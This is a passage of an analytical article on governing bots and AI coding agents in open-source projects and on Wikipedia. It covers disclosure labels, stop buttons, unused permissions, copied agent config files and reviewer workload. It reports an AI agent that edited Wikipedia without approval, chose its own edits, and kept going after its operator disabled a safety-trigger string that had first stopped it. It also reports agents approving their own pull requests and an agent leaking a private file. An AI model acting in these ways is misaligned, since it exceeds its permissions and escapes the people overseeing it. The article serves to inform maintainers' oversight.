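- **PocketBase**, a database and server program, has temporarily stopped accepting pull requests from anyone who isn't already a collaborator, citing spam from language models. Others can open an issue and link to their own copy of the code.

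The quoted rules don't include data on their effects. Hora and colleagues describe a study by Chen and colleagues, which analysed 385 policies and found that adopting one brought more disclosure of AI use, more engagement from maintainers and richer discussion in reviews. These outcomes are useful, but they don't measure whether projects accepted fewer faulty or malicious changes.

### Labels

A Wikipedia bot must have its own account, with a name that shows it is automated and a page that identifies its operator. Some software projects have considered similar rules. In *please document bot account policy*, a discussion among contributors to the Linux-based operating system Fedora, one person suggested recommending that bot usernames end in "bot" and adding a marker to the account system. Such a naming rule would help on GitHub, which lists machine accounts as ordinary users.

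Labels can also reduce scrutiny. Wikipedia hides approved bots' edits from its list of recent changes by default, so fewer people see them. And attackers can fake labels. The attacker who compromised tj-actions disguised a malicious change as the work of Renovate, a bot that maintainers were used to seeing.

In Hora and colleagues' sample, 48.8% of the policies require disclosure of AI-assisted work, but projects disagree about how to disclose it. Apache Kafka accepts a `Co-Authored-By` line in the commit message, which many coding agents add automatically. RustPython tells contributors not to use that line and to write `Assisted-by` instead, so an agent's default label can meet one project's policy but break another's.

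Maintainers would also need a way to find agents' work that nobody has labelled. Ghaleb (2026), in *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub*, trained a classifier on 33,580 pull requests from five coding agents, using features such as the length of commit messages. Its F1 score for identifying the right agent, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, was 97.2%. Ghaleb suggests using it to flag likely AI-generated pull requests. But every pull request in the test came from an agent, so the result doesn't show that the classifier can tell agents from people. It also recognised only 57% of Claude Code's pull requests.

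### Switching a bot off

Wessel and colleagues write that any member of Wikipedia's community can turn off a bot at any time. But the 2024 policy doesn't require operators to provide a stop button, though many bots have one. If a bot has no stop button, or the matter is urgent, editors ask an administrator to block its account.

A March 2026 incident shows why the block matters. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* describes an AI agent that wrote and edited articles without bot approval. After editors noticed, one of them posted a string of characters meant to trigger a safety feature in Claude, the model behind the agent. The agent went silent, and another editor blocked the account.

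Days later the agent answered a question on its own talk page, which blocked accounts can usually still edit. An editor posted the string again, but this time it had no effect. Another check of the agent's published code found evidence that its operator had changed it between the two attempts. Wikipedia then blocked the account from its talk page too, and the agent moved to a blog and a social network for AI agents.

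The string worked only as long as the operator's software responded to it, whereas Wikipedia could enforce the block itself. Written instructions to agents have the same weakness. For example, llama.cpp, a program for running language models, has one directing fully autonomous agents to stop and remove the project from their list of targets.

Wikipedia's rules were also written on the assumption that a bot would edit quickly. This one worked at a human pace, so its speed didn't reveal that it was a bot. According to Gizmodo, the agent's blog said that its operator told it to edit Wikipedia but that it chose the articles and made the changes without human approval. Wikipedia has since extended its ban on AI-written content beyond new articles, as Reporters' Lab's *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* explains. Editors may still use a model to suggest improvements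 to their own writing.

On GitHub, a maintainer who can edit workflow files can usually stop a bot that runs in a workflow, but removing an app normally takes an owner or repository administrator. A useful off switch also has to cancel the bot's credentials, which can stay active after the program stops. Cline removed its issue-sorting workflow promptly but left an exposed token active, and someone later used it.

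### Removing unused access

Wikipedia removes a bot's approval and special status if neither the bot nor its operator has been active for two years. The operator gets a week's notice and has to apply again to restart the bot. This rule catches abandoned bots, but it misses idle bots whose operators still edit and active bots that no longer need all their permissions. GitHub deletes tokens that go unused for a year, which leaves a similar gap.

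To find excess permissions in an active bot, a maintainer has to compare each permission with the bot's current task. Some projects have cut access after an attack, as reviewdog did when it withdrew write access from most contributors. Nobody seems to have measured how many excess permissions regular reviews remove, or how often they remove one a bot still needs.

### Copied configuration files

Projects also govern agents through configuration files, which contain written instructions and sometimes limits on tools. In *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents*, Madatha (2026) surveyed 10,008 public repositories that had agent configuration or GitHub Actions workflows. Only 846 had agent files.

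| Measure | Agent configuration files | GitHub Actions workflows |
|---|---|---|
| Number of files | 6,145 | 24,436 |
| Files with only one commit | 58.5% | 14.1% |
| Median age | 4 months | 17 months |
| Median commits per month | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Files that declare permissions | 0.5% | 33.4% |

Madatha's main finding is that, after adjusting for forks, 10.1% of files were exact copies of a file in another repository. The paper presents this as evidence that agent configurations spread by copying. But the percentage covers all 30,581 files in the table, four-fifths of which are ordinary workflows, so the share of copied agent files could be much higher or lower.

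The other differences are weaker evidence. Agent files are younger, so they have had less time to change, although they also had fewer commits per month. The permission figure comes from only 31 files, and Madatha calls it indicative because these formats have no standard way to declare permissions. An agent whose file lists no permissions may still have limits set elsewhere.

Madatha warns that the survey doesn't establish that weak governance causes incidents. The survey also didn't test whether Rel(AI)Build, the management tool the paper proposes, helps developers. Copying could help or harm security, since a copied file can spread a sensible restriction as easily as an overly broad permission. The risk is that a maintainer may adopt someone else's choices without reading them. A project could reduce that risk by reviewing these files as carefully as its workflows.

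### What human review catches

A person reviewing a pull request can notice code that does the wrong thing, does more than was asked or changes files it shouldn't. This is why Homebrew went back to requiring a maintainer's approval.

But bots can do more than merge changes. The attacker at SpotBugs collected secrets by running a workflow, the one at tj-actions moved version labels, and the agent in GitLost leaked a private file in a comment. A rule requiring review before changes reach the main branch wouldn't normally have covered any of these actions. An agent that works through a developer's account may also be able to give the required approval itself, as agents did at Manji's startup.

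Review also gets harder as the number of requests rises. In *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source*, Afroz, Miller and colleagues (2026) used activity from 2023 and 2024 to forecast 2025 activity in 294 widely used GitHub projects. The projects received 6.8% more pull requests than forecast. For people who contributed only once to a project, the share of pull requests merged was 18% below the forecast, which implies a fall from about 50% to 41%.

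Some projects had much larger increases. Kibana, a program for displaying data, received an average of 303 pull requests a week in 2023 and 545 in 2025. If its reviewers had spent the same total time on reviews in both years, they would have had 44% less time for each pull request in 2025.

It isn't clear whether AI caused these changes. Afroz and colleagues couldn't see who used it and had no comparison group unaffected by it. Their estimates are also rough, since the overall merge rate was only about one percentage point below the forecast, a smaller drop than for either one-time or recurring contributors. A lower merge rate could mean that reviewers caught more bad work or that they closed more pull requests unread. The study didn't count the defects that got through.

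The curl project, which makes a widely used tool for transferring data, used to pay people who reported security flaws. According to Afroz and colleagues, about one report in six was valid before AI-generated reports arrived, and one in 20 or 30 afterwards. The project ended the payments in January 2026. Maintainers who are tired from reading so many invalid reports are probably more likely to dismiss a valid one.

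Some projects respond by limiting how quickly requests arrive. Wikipedia asks operators to run most bots slowly enough for people to check their edits, usually at no more than 20 edits a minute. Kilo Code, an open-source coding agent, asks contributors to have no more than three pull requests open at a time. Such limits protect reviewers' attention, but nobody seems to have tested whether reviewers then catch more mistakes.

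### What strict rules cost

Afroz and colleagues also asked 229 people who work on open-source projects which responses they were likely to adopt. The most popular were stricter automated tests (73%) and closing suspicious submissions without review (71%). Only 34% were likely to have more people share the work of sorting submissions. Respondents mostly preferred measures that take the least effort.

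The researchers argue that closing submissions quickly may protect maintainers now but drive away newcomers who would later have shared the work. This is plausible, because a beginner's first attempt can look like careless AI output. But the damage would take years to appear, and the study's project data ends in December 2025.

Strict rules can keep out useful automation too. LLVM has made an exception for a bot that uses language models to help maintain some of its build files, but the exception required a written proposal and the Project Council's approval. LLVM's ban on unattended review tools may also exclude some that would save maintainers time. In the survey, 48% of respondents were likely to use AI reviewers as a first filter, though one maintainer the researchers interviewed thought language models were very poor at detecting each other's work.

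Wikipedia makes its approval process easier by letting the Bot Approvals Group approve simple, uncontroversial tasks without a trial. Nobody seems to have counted the useful bots that people gave up on because of such rules. Some projects have loosened their rules. NetBox, a tool for documenting computer networks, replaced its ban on AI-generated pull requests with guidance for coding agents.
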